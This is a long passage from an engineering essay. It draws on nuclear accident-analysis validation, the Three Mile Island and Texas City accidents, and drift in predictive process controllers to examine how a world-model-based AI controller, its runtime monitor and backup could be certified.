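The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.203 (2006) explains how to build and test such a model. The NRC issued it together with a matching plan for its own reviewers, *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005). Developers start by ranking the physical phenomena in the accident by how much each affects the limits. The code must model the highest-ranked phenomena relatively accurately but can treat the rest more crudely.

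Next, developers compare the code with two kinds of experiment. A separate-effects test isolates one phenomenon, such as steam condensing on cold water, and shows how wrong the code's equation for it can be. An integral test reproduces the accident in a small version of the whole cooling system, to check whether the phenomena interact as the code predicts. A test rig doesn't behave exactly like a reactor, so a scaling analysis has to identify the differences and estimate how they affect the comparison.

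The review plan requires developers to compare the code with every important measured variable, because two errors can cancel and make one prediction look good. Developers must also test the exact version they submit, since even a small change can alter results nobody expected it to affect. Data from working plants usually count only as supporting evidence, because plant instruments rarely record enough detail to test individual equations. This is a problem for digital twins, whose main advantage is a constant supply of such data.

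The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation for WCAP-16009-P, Revision 0* (2004) describes this process for a model from Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer. Reviewers compared Westinghouse's method with a 14-step procedure. Westinghouse had identified nine physical models that contributed significantly to the uncertainty, including those for the flow through the break, the fuel rods and the emergency water that bypasses the core. The NRC also confirms that the owner of each plant using the method has a process for keeping the analysed range of inputs wide enough to cover actual operation. This check supports the domain premise in the argument about the tank.

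The ranking relies on expert judgement, so it can leave out something important. A phenomenon that nobody lists gets no dedicated test and no range of uncertainty. Integral tests offer some protection because an unlisted effect can still appear in the rig, but only if it occurs at the rig's scale and in the materials used there.

### What 59 successful runs prove

To find the 95th percentile, Westinghouse's method draws random values for the uncertain inputs, runs the code and repeats. Suppose that more than 5 percent of all the cases the model could produce would exceed the limit. Each random run then has less than a 95 percent chance of staying below it, and the chance that 59 independent runs all stay below is less than

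0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

If all 59 runs stay below the limit, one can be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of the modelled cases do. In general, N successful runs give confidence 1 − γ^N that at least a fraction γ of cases is within the limit. With 58 runs the confidence is just under 95 percent, which is why the industry uses 59. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many inputs are uncertain or how complicated the code is. Making the same claim jointly for two results, such as temperature and oxidation, takes 93 runs.

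The engineer takes the highest temperature from the 59 runs as an upper bound on the 95th percentile. Shockling (2015), in the Westinghouse paper *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, tested this on 2,725 simulated accidents whose 95th percentile temperature he knew to be 1,771 °F. He drew 59 results at random 10,000 times and took the highest each time. These bounds averaged 1,921 °F and fell below 1,771 °F about 5 percent of the time, as the theory predicts. When he instead drew 181 results and took the fifth highest, which gives the same confidence, the average fell to 1,839 °F. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, also warn that a bound from 59 runs tends to overestimate the 95th percentile substantially.

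Shockling stresses that the claim is about what the code predicts, and would apply directly to a real reactor only if the code were perfect. He found that random errors in the code make the method slightly safer, because extra scatter tends to raise the highest results. He also tested constant errors, but only ones that made the code predict temperatures that were too high.

An omitted effect can also make the bound too low. Suppose the real cladding is always 100 °F hotter than the code predicts. If we approximate Shockling's 10,000 bounds by a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, the bound from 59 runs falls below the real 95th percentile about 31 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. With 181 runs it falls below about 76 percent of the time. The larger sample does worse because it removes most of the overestimate that had offset the error. More runs wouldn't reveal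 the problem with the tank either, because its outlet cannot block in the model and the level would stay below 4 metres in every random run, whether there were 59 or 59,000.

The rule also doesn't show where the remaining 5 percent of cases lie. According to NEI Magazine, Westinghouse and others originally used separate codes for small and large breaks because different phenomena dominate them, but Westinghouse later developed a single method for all sizes. NRC staff questioned whether the sampling rule still worked across the whole range, and Westinghouse had to defend it. If every break in a narrow range of sizes would overheat the fuel, and that range made up 4 percent of the modelled cases, the claim that 95 percent of cases are safe could still be true.

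Sometimes the omission is in the specification. Researchers found ways for cladding to become brittle that the old limits did not account for, and the NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new limits in response. More simulation runs could not have revealed the omission, because every run checked the cladding against the old limits. McCree's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling System Requirements and Related Fuel Cladding Acceptance Criteria* presented the NRC staff's final version to the commissioners in 2016. Ten years later, the eCFR still gives the old limits of 2,200 °F and 17 percent, and the section was last amended in 2007.

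### Relief valves and gas clouds

A pressure vessel has a relief valve that is usually held shut by a spring and opens if the pressure gets too high. At a refinery, many of these valves discharge into one pipe network leading to a flare, where the gas burns. The flare system has to handle events such as a site-wide power failure, when cooling stops and dozens of valves may open.

The American Petroleum Institute's Standard 521, the usual guide to designing flare systems, allows engineers to calculate the load by dynamic simulation. The traditional method is to estimate each vessel's largest discharge and add them up. If three vessels peak at 100, 80 and 60 tonnes an hour, the flare must handle 240. A simulation might show that the peaks come several minutes apart and the combined flow never exceeds 150, so the company can build a smaller flare or connect another unit to the existing one.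 But the lower figure is safe only if the simulated timing is right, whereas the sum is safe whatever the timing, provided the individual peaks are right. Under the standard, designers also should not count on helpful action by the ordinary control system when they size a relief valve.

The safety case for a terminal that stores liquefied natural gas depends on how far a cloud of gas might drift after a spill. The liquid is stored at about −160 °C, and its vapour is initially heavier than air, so it spreads along the ground until it warms and mixes. The US siting rule, 49 CFR 193.2059, set a limit of 2.5 percent gas in air, about half the lowest concentration at which methane can burn. Companies had to calculate how far the gas would travel before thinning to that limit, assuming weather that carries it further than the site's weather does at least 90 percent of the time. The area within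 that distance is the exclusion zone, where there are restrictions on who may use the land.

The rule named a model called DEGADIS and let the federal pipeline safety regulator approve others that experiments had validated. In 2011 the regulator approved specific versions of two commercial programs, PHAST and FLACS, using an evaluation protocol that compared predictions with wind-tunnel experiments and with field trials in which researchers had spilled liquefied gas and measured the cloud. A common standard in this field is that at least half the predictions should be within a factor of two of the measurements. Halving the concentration limit therefore gives a margin about as large as an ordinary error, but doesn't cover every error. The calculation also assumes a particular size of spill, so the distance it gives might be too short for a larger one.

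### What a certificate for an AI system could borrow

The three cases have a similar structure, although relief systems have less outside review than the other two.

| | Emergency core cooling | Relief and flare systems | Gas terminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How hot does the fuel get after a pipe breaks? | How much gas must the system carry away? | How far does flammable gas drift? |
| Limit | 2,200 °F, among others | Usually 10 percent above a vessel's rated pressure, for a single valve | 2.5 percent gas in air |
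| Experiments | Heated rods and scaled cooling systems | Flow tests of valves, and some plant data | Field spills and wind tunnels |
| Who accepts the model | The NRC | Mostly the company, following industry standards | The federal pipeline safety regulator |
| What works without the model during an accident | Emergency pumps and the containment building | Spring-loaded valves | Distance, walls around the spill, shut-off valves |

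An AI controller with a narrow job could have the first two of these. "Does the tank overflow?" is as narrow as any question in the table, and 4 metres is a good limit. Finding a number that stands for harm in general is much harder. Even for nuclear fuel, researchers were still correcting the number chosen to stand for harm forty years after regulators chose it.

Developers could also test the parts of a world model in separate-effects experiments and the whole model in integral experiments. For reactor simulations, the review plan calls for such tests across the full range of accident conditions, which is possible because engineers define the accident in advance. A controller that can choose among many actions partly determines the conditions it will face, so its developers would have to restrict those actions or test the model under all the conditions they might produce.

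An AI controller's world model also has to be more reliable than a plant's safety analysis. NRC reviewers judged a 95 percent probability of staying within the limit sufficient because the analysis already assumes a large break and a failure in the emergency equipment. If such breaks happened once in 100,000 years of reactor operation (an illustrative figure), a 5 percent chance of exceeding the limit would mean exceeding it about once in 2 million years. An AI controller relies on its world model at every step of ordinary operation, so a 5 percent chance of a dangerous model error would be far too high.

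Governments could create an AI regulator, but besides the power to refuse a certificate, it would need its own world model and people who could run it. The NRC similarly built its own simulation codes, and reported in the Federal Register that twenty years of experience had shown independent analysis to be the most effective way to review a company's method.

The NRC's rule on errors would be easier to copy. Owners must report at least once a year any error that affects the calculated temperature, or within 30 days if it changes the temperature by more than 50 °F. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel, so one of +30 °F and another of −30 °F count as 60 °F. The NRC requires reports of both because a large error in either direction casts doubt on the whole model. A certificate for an AI system could carry the same reporting duty from its first day.

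The most valuable thing to borrow from these plants is their protective layers, but whether similar layers are available depends on what the AI system controls. The general design criteria for US reactors, reprinted by CustomsMobile, have separate entries for the independence of protection systems and their separation from control systems. In an accident, the emergency pumps start on simple signals such as low pressure, without waiting for a simulation. If the cooling calculation was wrong about how much water the core needs, the pumps will still start on time but may deliver too little, and the containment building then has to hold the radioactive material that escapes from the fuel.

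The float switch is such a protective layer for an AI system that runs a tank, and a wall around the tank could catch a spill. It is much less clear what an equivalent switch would measure or shut off for an AI system that writes software or gives advice.

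## Operating conditions the model was never tested in

American regulators expect reactor owners to test an accident model against experiments under accident conditions. Few other plant models get such a test. Engineers mostly compare them with the plant's own records, nearly all of which come from normal operation.

A useful statement of a model's validation domain specifies the quantity it predicts, the operating conditions, and the accuracy the job needs. For the storage tank, it might be "the level, within 5 centimetres, for inflows of 0.03 to 0.10 cubic metres a second, with the outlet open". The claim "we validated the model against plant data" leaves all of this out, and the data may be irrelevant to the job.

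While the tank's level is steady, the accumulation term in its balance is zero whatever the floor area is. Data from years of steady running therefore fit an area of 5 square metres as well as an area of 10. The difference appears only in an upset. If the level is 2.2 metres and the net inflow jumps to 0.10 cubic metres a second, the larger tank reaches its 4-metre limit in 180 seconds and the smaller one in 90. An engineer can measure a tank's floor with a tape, but many of the numbers that determine how fast a plant changes are much harder to measure.

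Checking that each measurement lies within its historical range doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a vessel's pressure and level have each been both high and low, but have always risen and fallen together. A high level with a low pressure is then within both ranges, but nobody has tested the model on that combination. The physics can also change in an upset. Water starts to boil, flow reverses through a stopped pump, or a vessel runs empty or fills to the top. The model's equations may leave out these effects because they don't occur in steady operation.

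### How much riskier start-up is

Every plant goes through a planned departure from normal operation when it starts up. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, cites an internal analysis in which the oil company Amoco concluded in 1996, from 15 years of operations, that incidents were 10 times more likely during start-up than during normal operation.

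Other figures are less reliable. The industry-sponsored Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) says incidents happen five times as often during start-up as during normal operation. According to CSB's *Safety Digest*, CCPS also found that most process safety incidents happen during start-up. If the first figure is an hourly rate, both claims can be true only if plants spend more than a sixth of their time starting up, which is far too much for a refinery. Both claims go back to a 1995 guideline that cites a 1992 survey of large property losses.

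Another popular figure is that half of all incidents happen during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent operations. Safety+Health's *CSB spotlights process unit startups, shutdowns in new 'Safety Digest'* traces it to a 2010 study led by ExxonMobil. *Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety Incidents*, an article by the analyst firm LNS Research, concedes that recent data to check it are not readily available. If the title is right, an hour of such operations is nine times as risky as any other hour, close to Amoco's result.

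In a quite different count, CCPS's *Startup Hazards* (2005) reports that only three of the 38 major incidents the CSB had investigated since 1998 happened while continuous equipment was starting up, although those three killed 22 people. The count leaves out batch processes, and the CSB doesn't pick its cases at random. I trust the evidence that start-up is several times riskier per hour, but not any particular estimate of its share of incidents.

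Bad models cause only some of this. Chemical Processing's *Tame Your Transient Operations* says that people have to intervene more during transient operations such as start-up, and that operators and their procedures are often the key layer of protection. But these periods supply very little data. One tower at BP's Texas City refinery started up 19 times in five years. If each start-up took a day, start-ups would make up about 1 percent of the record. A model that was wrong by 1 centimetre in normal running and by 50 centimetres in start-up would have an average error of about 1.5 centimetres, so it would seem excellent to anyone who looked only at the average.

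### The simulator at Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania kept its cooling water liquid at more than 500 °F by holding it under pressure. A tank of water and steam called the pressuriser controlled that pressure. Operators learned to watch the tank's water level. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) describes their rule that a high enough level meant there was enough water.

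The rule works while the pressuriser contains the only steam in the system. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser stuck open. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser. The level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, and for more than two hours they didn't recognise the leak. The accident severely damaged the reactor.

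The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission, 1979) examined the simulator on which the operators had trained, which belonged to the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. Before the accident, the simulator could not show the pressuriser level rising while the pressure fell. The training also left out accidents in which several things fail at once. No exercise on that simulator could have shown the operators where their rule fails, though the Commission doesn't claim that the simulator taught them the wrong rule, and it also blames confusing procedures and shallow training. The operators had scored above the national average in their licensing examinations and operating tests.

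Some engineers already knew about the effect. More than a year earlier, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, had analysed a case in which the level rose while the pressure fell. The President's Commission reports that his analysis reached Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC, but nobody told the companies running the reactors. In 1977, operators at another plant, Davis-Besse, had also mistakenly interrupted the emergency cooling, without serious consequences.

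The President's Commission found a similar gap in the safety analysis. Engineers had studied large pipe breaks in detail, and many assumed they need not worry about smaller accidents if a plant could survive a large break. A small leak is less violent, but it lasts longer and gives people time to make things worse. The analysis also left out operators, who could switch off the cooling. Roger Mattson, a senior NRC official, described a "mindset" in which the operator was "a force for good", so leaving operators out seemed a conservative choice. The Commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the cooling on.

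As early as 1975, the NRC had considered requiring more instruments for diagnosing accidents. The industry objected, partly because the instruments would cover accidents more severe than those the plants were designed for. The control room therefore could not display the full range of temperatures measured in the core. A company that collects data only within a model's domain will have trouble finding out when the plant has left that domain.

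### The falling level at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at Texas City were restarting a tower 170 feet tall that separated light from heavy hydrocarbons. Its level transmitter covered a span of only 5 feet, in the bottom 9 feet of the tower. The conversion from its reading to a level was a tiny model:

level in feet = 4 + 5 × reading ÷ 100

The valve that should have let liquid out of the bottom was closed. CSB investigators later reconstructed the true level:

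| Time | Reading (%) | Level implied by the reading (feet) | True level (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93 | 8.65 | 67 |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88 | 8.4 | 98 |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80 | 8.0 | 140 |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78 | 7.9 | 158 |

Ten minutes after the last of these readings, liquid flowed out of the top. The explosion that followed killed 15 people and injured 180.

CCPS's *Instrumentation* (2007), a bulletin for plant workers, explains how a reading can fall while a column fills. The instrument contains a displacer, a body that hangs in the liquid and seems lighter as more of it is submerged. In simplified form,

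reading = fraction submerged × (density of the liquid ÷ density assumed in calibration)

Once the liquid covers the displacer, the submerged fraction stays at 1 and the reading depends only on density. Heating the liquid makes it less dense, so the reading falls. If heating caused the whole drop from 97 to 78 percent that morning, the liquid around the displacer had become about 20 percent less dense.

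The CSB names a different likely cause, calibration for the wrong density, but the two explanations are compatible. Using the right density for hot liquid would have corrected this parameter error and kept the reading at about 100 percent or above, which might have alarmed somebody. But no calibration could have corrected the structural error of using the instrument above 9 feet, because a submerged displacer can't distinguish a level of 10 feet from one of 158 feet.

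The operator at the control board believed the reading because he expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up. One high-level alarm had been on since the night shift, but operators routinely filled the tower past the level that triggered it. A second, independent alarm failed to sound, which he took as confirmation of the reading. The sight glass was too dirty for anyone to see the liquid through it.

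A mass balance would have exposed the error. About 20,000 barrels a day were entering the tower and little or nothing was leaving. In a tower 12.5 feet wide, that raises the level by about 38 feet an hour. The night shift had left the level at 13 feet, so rising at that rate from 9:51 a.m., it would reach 67 feet by 11:16, the same as the investigators' figure. The outflow meter was wrong too, and showed about 4,100 barrels a day when the valve was shut. Even using that reading, the balance gives about 56 feet. But the control system displayed the inflow and outflow on separate screens and didn't calculate the balance.

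The refinery had plenty of warning. The level had risen above the transmitter's range in 15 of the 19 previous start-ups, in eight of them for over an hour. BP investigated none of these, although none had filled the tower as high as the last one. In an earlier review of the relief system, engineers had excluded overfilling from their analysis as not credible. They relied on this same transmitter and its alarm, but the transmitter would stop working if the tower overfilled.

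The protective layers were also designed for a limited range of conditions. The relief valves opened as they should, but their designers had expected mainly vapour. The valves discharged liquid into a drum and stack that could hold 22,800 gallons, connected to a tower that could hold 154,800. The drum filled, and the liquid spilled out of the stack.

### Full-scale gas explosions

Engineers can sometimes extend the range of conditions a model has been tested in by paying for an experiment. When gas burns on an offshore platform, the flame speeds up as it passes pipes and vessels, because the turbulence behind them makes the gas burn faster. Faster burning speeds up the flow, which creates more turbulence. This effect builds up with distance, so a model that works for a small test chamber may fail for a whole platform.

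In the 1990s, a joint industry project tested explosions at a realistic scale at Spadeadam in northern England. According to the Fire and Blast Information Group (FABIG), the rig was a steel structure up to 28 metres long, 12 metres wide and 8 metres high. Steel obstacles of various sizes inside it represented equipment. The project's summary report, FABIG's *Blast and Fire Engineering for Topside Structures Phase 2*, covers medium-scale tests of the effect of size and an exercise to evaluate explosion models against the new data.

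The quantity that engineers compare also matters. HSE's *Response spectra for explosion resistant design and assessment*, published by Britain's safety regulator, compares the Spadeadam results with pressure traces simulated in FLACS. It examines how a structure would respond to each trace, given the structure's strength and natural motion. This is a more robust test of whether a simulation is pessimistic than comparing the pressures directly. A model could match the highest pressure but get the duration wrong, and a wall may survive a short pulse but not a long one. American regulators approved FLACS for predicting how far gas drifts from a terminal, but that approval is not evidence that it predicts explosions well.

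HySEA, a hydrogen safety project, asked modellers to submit blind predictions for two explosions in a shipping container by 2 September 2016, before the experiments were complete (Skjold, 2017). These first cases were fairly simple, with gas that was evenly mixed and still. In a later round with unevenly mixed gas, several teams did reasonably well at predicting how the hydrogen would form layers, but the predicted explosion pressures varied widely. Accuracy on layering was therefore poor evidence of accuracy on pressure, even within a single experiment.

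In later large-scale tests for offshore platforms, a common shortcut also systematically underpredicted the strength of the explosions. The shortcut replaces an uneven cloud of gas with a smaller, perfectly mixed one that should explode about as strongly. Engineers could have discovered this problem only by testing uneven clouds, because the shortcut introduces no error when the cloud is already evenly mixed.

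### Why learned models can be confidently wrong

A model learned from data has all of these problems and fewer built-in balances to limit its errors. It is trained to match examples, but many functions match them equally well and give different outputs elsewhere. Which one training finds depends on things like the type of network, which have little to do with the plant.

Boiling water is a good example. As a surface heats past the water's boiling point, it boils the water faster and sheds more heat. In the textbook curve for atmospheric pressure, the heat flow peaks at roughly 1,000 kilowatts per square metre when the surface is about 30 °C above boiling. Then a film of steam forms and insulates the surface, and at about 120 °C above boiling the flow is only around 25 kilowatts per square metre. If a network is trained only on data from surfaces less than 30 °C above boiling, the heat flow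 in that data always rises with temperature. Even if the network predicted that the flow would level off at its maximum, it would overestimate the cooling at 120 °C above boiling by a factor of about 40.

A common way to detect such errors is to train several networks and see whether they disagree. Write the prediction of network i as

prediction_i = truth + b + e_i

where b is the error that all the networks share and e_i is the rest. The spread of the predictions depends only on e_i. If every network has learned that hotter surfaces cool better, they can agree closely and all be wrong. Disagreement is a good reason to distrust a prediction, but agreement outside the data is a weak reason to trust one.

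Another method, conformal prediction, puts a band around each prediction, wide enough to have contained the true value in, say, 95 percent of past cases. On average, the bands will also contain the true value in about 95 percent of new cases of the same kind. But if start-up makes up 1 percent of the hours, the bands can miss the true value in every hour of start-up and still reach 95 percent overall, provided they contain it in 96 percent of the other hours. Engineers can calibrate a separate band for start-up, but they need data from enough start-ups.

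More data from untested conditions don't help if the data are wrong. At Texas City, whenever the level rose above the transmitter's range, the plant recorded the submerged transmitter's reading, and nothing recorded the true level. A network trained on past start-ups would probably have learned, as the operators had, that the reading falls as the tower heats. It might have predicted the reading quite accurately on the morning of the explosion, even though the reading was wrong.

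### A plant has to leave its normal domain to start

The proposal addresses this by having the world model represent its own uncertainty and by forbidding actions that might take the system outside the conditions the model covers. This is sensible when the system is already in those conditions and can stay there. But a plant begins cold and empty, so if the model covers only steady running, a verifier that follows the rule strictly will never let the plant start.

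The company could leave start-up to people and certify the AI controller for steady running only. The certificate would then cover only tested conditions, but it would exclude the riskiest hours. The company could also extend the certified conditions in stages, as engineers already do with new plants. They circulate water before they introduce anything flammable, and they compare the plant with the model at each stage before moving to the next. Each stage still takes the plant into untested conditions, but the step is small and the operators can reverse it.

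A third option is to use a cruder model that remains sound during start-up. For the Texas City tower, a verifier could ignore the level transmitter, count all the liquid pumped in since the tower was empty and assume that none had left. At 12:42 p.m., this count gives a level of about 122 feet, 18 feet below the true level of 140, mostly because the liquid had expanded as it warmed. If the verifier allowed for expansion by adding 25 percent to the count, and stopped the feed when the adjusted level reached 120 feet, it would have done so at about noon that day, more than an hour before the tower overflowed.

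This rule needs only a flow meter, the width of the tower and a limit on how much the liquid can expand, with no data from previous accidents. But it would also stop a normal start-up after a few hours, because it doesn't subtract the liquid that leaves. To fix that, the company needs an outflow measurement it can trust, perhaps confirmed by the rising level in the storage tank. This better equipment would make the crude model useful, as the faster valve did in the earlier example.

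Switching to the backup controller can also add risk, because its safe state will often be a shutdown, and the plant then has to start again. If Amoco's factor of 10 is a ratio per hour and each restart takes a day, a runtime monitor that shuts the plant down by mistake once a month would add 12 days of start-up a year and raise the expected number of incidents by about 30 percent. A monitor that reacts to everything unfamiliar could therefore make a plant more dangerous than one with a slightly higher tolerance would.

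### An effect that nobody listed

Keeping the controller within the domain works only if someone has defined the domain using the right variables. In the tank example, nobody would think to limit flow through a drain line that isn't in the model. The model also wouldn't represent any uncertainty about that flow, just as the ranking of phenomena in nuclear licensing assigns no uncertainty range to unlisted effects.

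The runtime monitor might still detect the consequences. At Three Mile Island, the pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, a combination the training simulator could not produce. A monitor that compared the plant with that simulator could have flagged the mismatch early in the accident. But detecting that the model is wrong doesn't determine what the backup controller should do. If the backup had used the operators' rule about pressuriser level, it would have cut back the water as they did. The automatic emergency cooling only had to keep running, and it could do that without an estimate of how much water was in the reactor.

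At Texas City, a monitor that checked the level reading against expectations would not have raised an alarm, because everyone expected the reading to fall. The mass balance would have caught the error, since it used different instruments and didn't depend on how the displacer worked. A monitor can therefore detect an unlisted effect only if the effect disturbs something that the monitor measures and the model predicts. Designers can make detection more likely by giving the monitor its own sensors and a check based on conservation of mass or energy. Such a check would reveal an unlisted drain line, because the known pipes couldn't account for all the liquid. An AI system whose surroundings obey no comparable balance would need another check that stays valid when its world model fails.

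## Drift: a valid model of a plant that has changed

A model can pass every test, for both start-up and steady running, and still be wrong two years later because the plant has changed. Temperatures, pressures and flows may all still be within the ranges that engineers tested, but the same valve position no longer produces the same temperature.

### Four ways a plant changes

Slow wear is the most familiar cause of drift. Deposits build up inside a heat exchanger (fouling), and less heat passes through its walls. A catalyst loses activity over months of use. The model usually has a parameter for the changing quantity, such as a heat-transfer coefficient or a reaction rate, so the result is a parameter error. Wear causes a structural error if it introduces an effect that the model leaves out. For example, an ageing catalyst might start to make a by-product, or a corroded tube might leak one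 stream into another.

The feed and the surroundings can change much faster. A refinery may process a different crude oil every week, and its cooling water is warmer in summer. If the model takes the feed's composition as an input, someone only has to enter the new value. If the new feed contains a substance the model has no term for, the error is structural. Predictive controllers are especially sensitive to such changes. *Advanced Process Control Optimum Maintenance* (Madihally, Rhinehart and Mayo, 2020) describes the typical controller model as a linear approximation of the process near one operating point. A full simulator might handle a heavier crude correctly while the controller's model has the wrong numbers for it.

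People also alter the equipment. Lehman (2021), in *Sustain and Improve APC Performance without Breaking the Bank*, gives examples ranging from a replaced valve or heat exchanger to a major project to raise capacity. A bigger valve of the same type causes a parameter error, and a new bypass line causes a structural one. Campos, Teixeira and colleagues describe a case at the Brazilian oil company Petrobras in *Challenges and problems with advanced control and optimization technologies*. After a shutdown in October 2008, a crude distillation tower had new trays, the plates on which vapour and liquid meet. The company planned to adjust its optimiser's model for them before letting the optimiser send targets to the plant.

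Finally, a sensor can change while the plant stays the same. If a thermometer drifts until it reads 2 °C too high, the process model is still right, and the parameter error is in the conversion from the sensor's signal to a temperature. If a contractor has moved the thermometer to a different pipe, it measures a different quantity, and changing the conversion won't correct that.

A 2 °C gap between prediction and measurement looks the same in all of these cases, but the right response differs. Refitting the process model is correct if the exchanger has fouled, but would make a good model wrong if the thermometer is faulty, so the reading is worth checking against a second thermometer first.

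### How fast predictive controllers lose their benefit

Predictive controllers provide the most evidence on how quickly drift matters, because companies install them to make money and can notice when a controller stops doing so. Campos and colleagues, who work for Petrobras, call the decline in these controllers' performance well known and widely reported. They write that operators end up switching off a controller if nobody maintains it.

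The published figures are bad, though imprecise. *Best practices improve control system performance*, in Oil & Gas Journal, reports that predictive controllers and real-time optimisers commonly lose half their original value within three years, and that within five years the company often starts a new project much like the original. It also estimates that 25 percent of predictive controllers fail within months of commissioning, and that another 40 percent fail within about three years, with inadequate support and no monitoring.

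Hydrocarbon Processing's *APC maintenance scheduling* cites several articles that report an even faster decline. APC, or advanced process control, mostly means predictive controllers. After 18 to 24 months, more than half of installations had been removed or were performing no better than the plant had before. The article names process drift as a primary reason. Madihally and colleagues make the same claim in nearly the same words, so the two probably count as one piece of evidence. The thesis *Advanced process control maintenance capital project management and continuous improvement* gives a reported lifespan of 18 to 48 months for controllers on process units that last 20 to 30 years. Since a controller typically pays for itself within a year, a company can profit from one that it later neglects.

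These figures are hard to reconcile with others. Oil & Gas Journal also cites a survey, reported by Shell, in which controllers were switched on 86 percent of the time on average, and a study of ethylene plants that found 77 percent. If 65 percent of controllers failed within three years, the averages should be much lower, unless the surveys left out abandoned controllers or companies kept rebuilding them. Time switched on can also overstate the benefit, because an operator can leave a controller running and narrow its limits until it can hardly move a valve. Campos and colleagues list those limits among the things maintenance staff need to check.

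Drift does not explain all of the decline. Campos and colleagues list fouling, feed quality and faulty instruments among the causes, but also changed production goals and a lack of qualified staff. The Chemical Engineer's *Making APC Work* blames a lack of organisational discipline and finds no flaw in the technology. The two explanations are compatible, because drift makes the model wrong and correcting it takes discipline. A loss of around half the benefit in two or three years without upkeep seems plausible, but most of the evidence is second-hand, so the exact rate is unreliable.

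Lost profit is also an imperfect guide to how long a safety certificate would last. A controller with a poor model may earn nothing and still be safe, because its limits and the plant's automatic trips still work. But a certificate that allows only a small model error could lapse long before anyone notices a fall in profit.

### How long a monitor takes to detect drift

A runtime monitor can detect drift by tracking the residual, the difference between measurement and prediction. While the model is accurate, the residual is measurement noise scattered around zero. Drift shifts the residual's average away from zero.

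Suppose a certificate is valid as long as the model's temperature predictions are within 2 °C of the true temperature. The thermometer's noise has a standard deviation of 1 °C, and fouling adds 0.2 °C a day to the model's error. The error reaches 2 °C on day 10, after which the certificate is no longer valid. To avoid false alarms, the engineers set the alarm at three standard deviations, or 3 °C. The error reaches that level on day 15, five days after the certificate lapsed.

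Noise may set the alarm off sooner. With one reading a day, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one exceeds 3 °C by day 10. Taking single readings more often would raise that chance, but at one a minute, noise alone would trigger the alarm about twice a day in a plant with no drift, and operators would soon ignore it.

Averaging works better. The average of 16 independent readings has a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √16 = 0.25 °C, so the engineers can lower the alarm to 0.75 °C without making a false alarm more likely at each check. The error reaches 0.75 °C on about day 4, which leaves six days to act. In general, if the certificate allows an error E, the error grows at a rate r, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the alarm is set at k standard deviations of an average of N readings,

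warning time = (E − kσ ÷ √N) ÷ r

A negative result means that the alarm comes too late.

| Readings in each average | Alarm level (°C) | Day the error reaches it | Compared with day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 15 | 5 days late |
| 4, independent | 1.50 | 7.5 | 2.5 days early |
| 16, independent | 0.75 | 3.75 | 6.25 days early |
| 16, each strongly correlated with the last | 2.35 | 11.8 | 1.8 days late |

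The last row assumes a correlation of 0.9 between successive readings. Readings taken close together are often similar because the control system smooths them or a brief disturbance affects several in a row. Sixteen such readings carry less information than two independent ones. If the engineers overlooked this and set the alarm at 0.75 °C, it would give a false alarm at about one check in six. Spreading the readings over a whole day makes them less correlated.

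But a daily average is too slow to catch a sudden fault. When the tank's outlet blocks, the operators have 180 seconds to respond. The monitor therefore needs a fast check with a high threshold as well as a slow one with a low threshold.

### Drift that no averaging reveals

Averaging reduces noise in what the monitor measures. It does nothing about quantities that nobody measures, and these can drift too. The tank's backup controller, for example, relies on an inlet valve that closes in time. The certificate assumes that the whole response takes 180 seconds. If corrosion makes the valve stick and the response takes 240 seconds, no reading changes, because the valve is open in normal operation. When the outlet blocks and the backup acts at 2.2 metres, the level rises by

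0.10 × 240 ÷ 10 = 2.4 metres

and reaches 4.6 metres, well over the limit of 4. The monitor could have compared levels and flows for years without finding this. Somebody has to close the valve from time to time and measure how long the response takes.

Feedback control can also mask drift in a quantity that the monitor does measure. Suppose a heater warms a stream to 150 °C, and its steam valve is 60 percent open when the heater is clean. As the heater fouls, the controller opens the valve by another 5 percentage points each month to hold the temperature. A monitor that checks only the temperature finds no drift for eight months. Then the valve is fully open and the temperature begins to fall. The valve's position would have revealed the drift much earlier. A monitor should therefore compare both the controlled quantity and the controller's action with the model's predictions. This matters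 more with a more capable controller, which can compensate for longer.

Many predictive controllers also mask drift by shifting their predictions to match the latest measurement. If the temperature is 2 °C higher than predicted, the controller adds 2 °C to all its later predictions. This corrects a constant offset, so the controller can work tolerably with an outdated model, but it doesn't correct the model's estimate of how strongly the temperature responds to the valve. That estimate matters most when the controller has to make a large move.

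### How recalibration can hide a missing term

When the monitor detects drift, recalibrating the model works if a parameter really has changed. If the model lacks a term, recalibration may hide the problem without fixing it.

Take the tank with a floor area of 10 square metres and a forgotten drain line that adds 0.01 cubic metres a second. The flow meters on the known pipes show 0.04 more coming in than going out. The level actually rises by 0.05 ÷ 10 = 0.005 metres a second, but the model predicts 0.004. An engineer who trusts the equation can make it fit by changing the floor area:

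A = 0.04 ÷ 0.005 = 8 square metres

The residual is now zero, so the monitor stops flagging a mismatch. But suppose the operators then set the known inflow equal to the known outflow. The model predicts a steady level, while the level in the real tank rises 3.6 metres in an hour because of liquid from the drain line. The engineer has replaced a correct floor area with a wrong one, and the model still has no term for the extra liquid.

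Checking a wider range of parameters wouldn't help. A verifier could check every floor area from 5 to 50 square metres and still miss the danger, because no floor area makes the modelled level rise when the net flow is zero. If recalibration reduces the floor area by a fifth, that is a good reason to suspect the equation. The engineer could find the error by measuring the floor, or by testing the recalibrated model in conditions other than those used to fit it.

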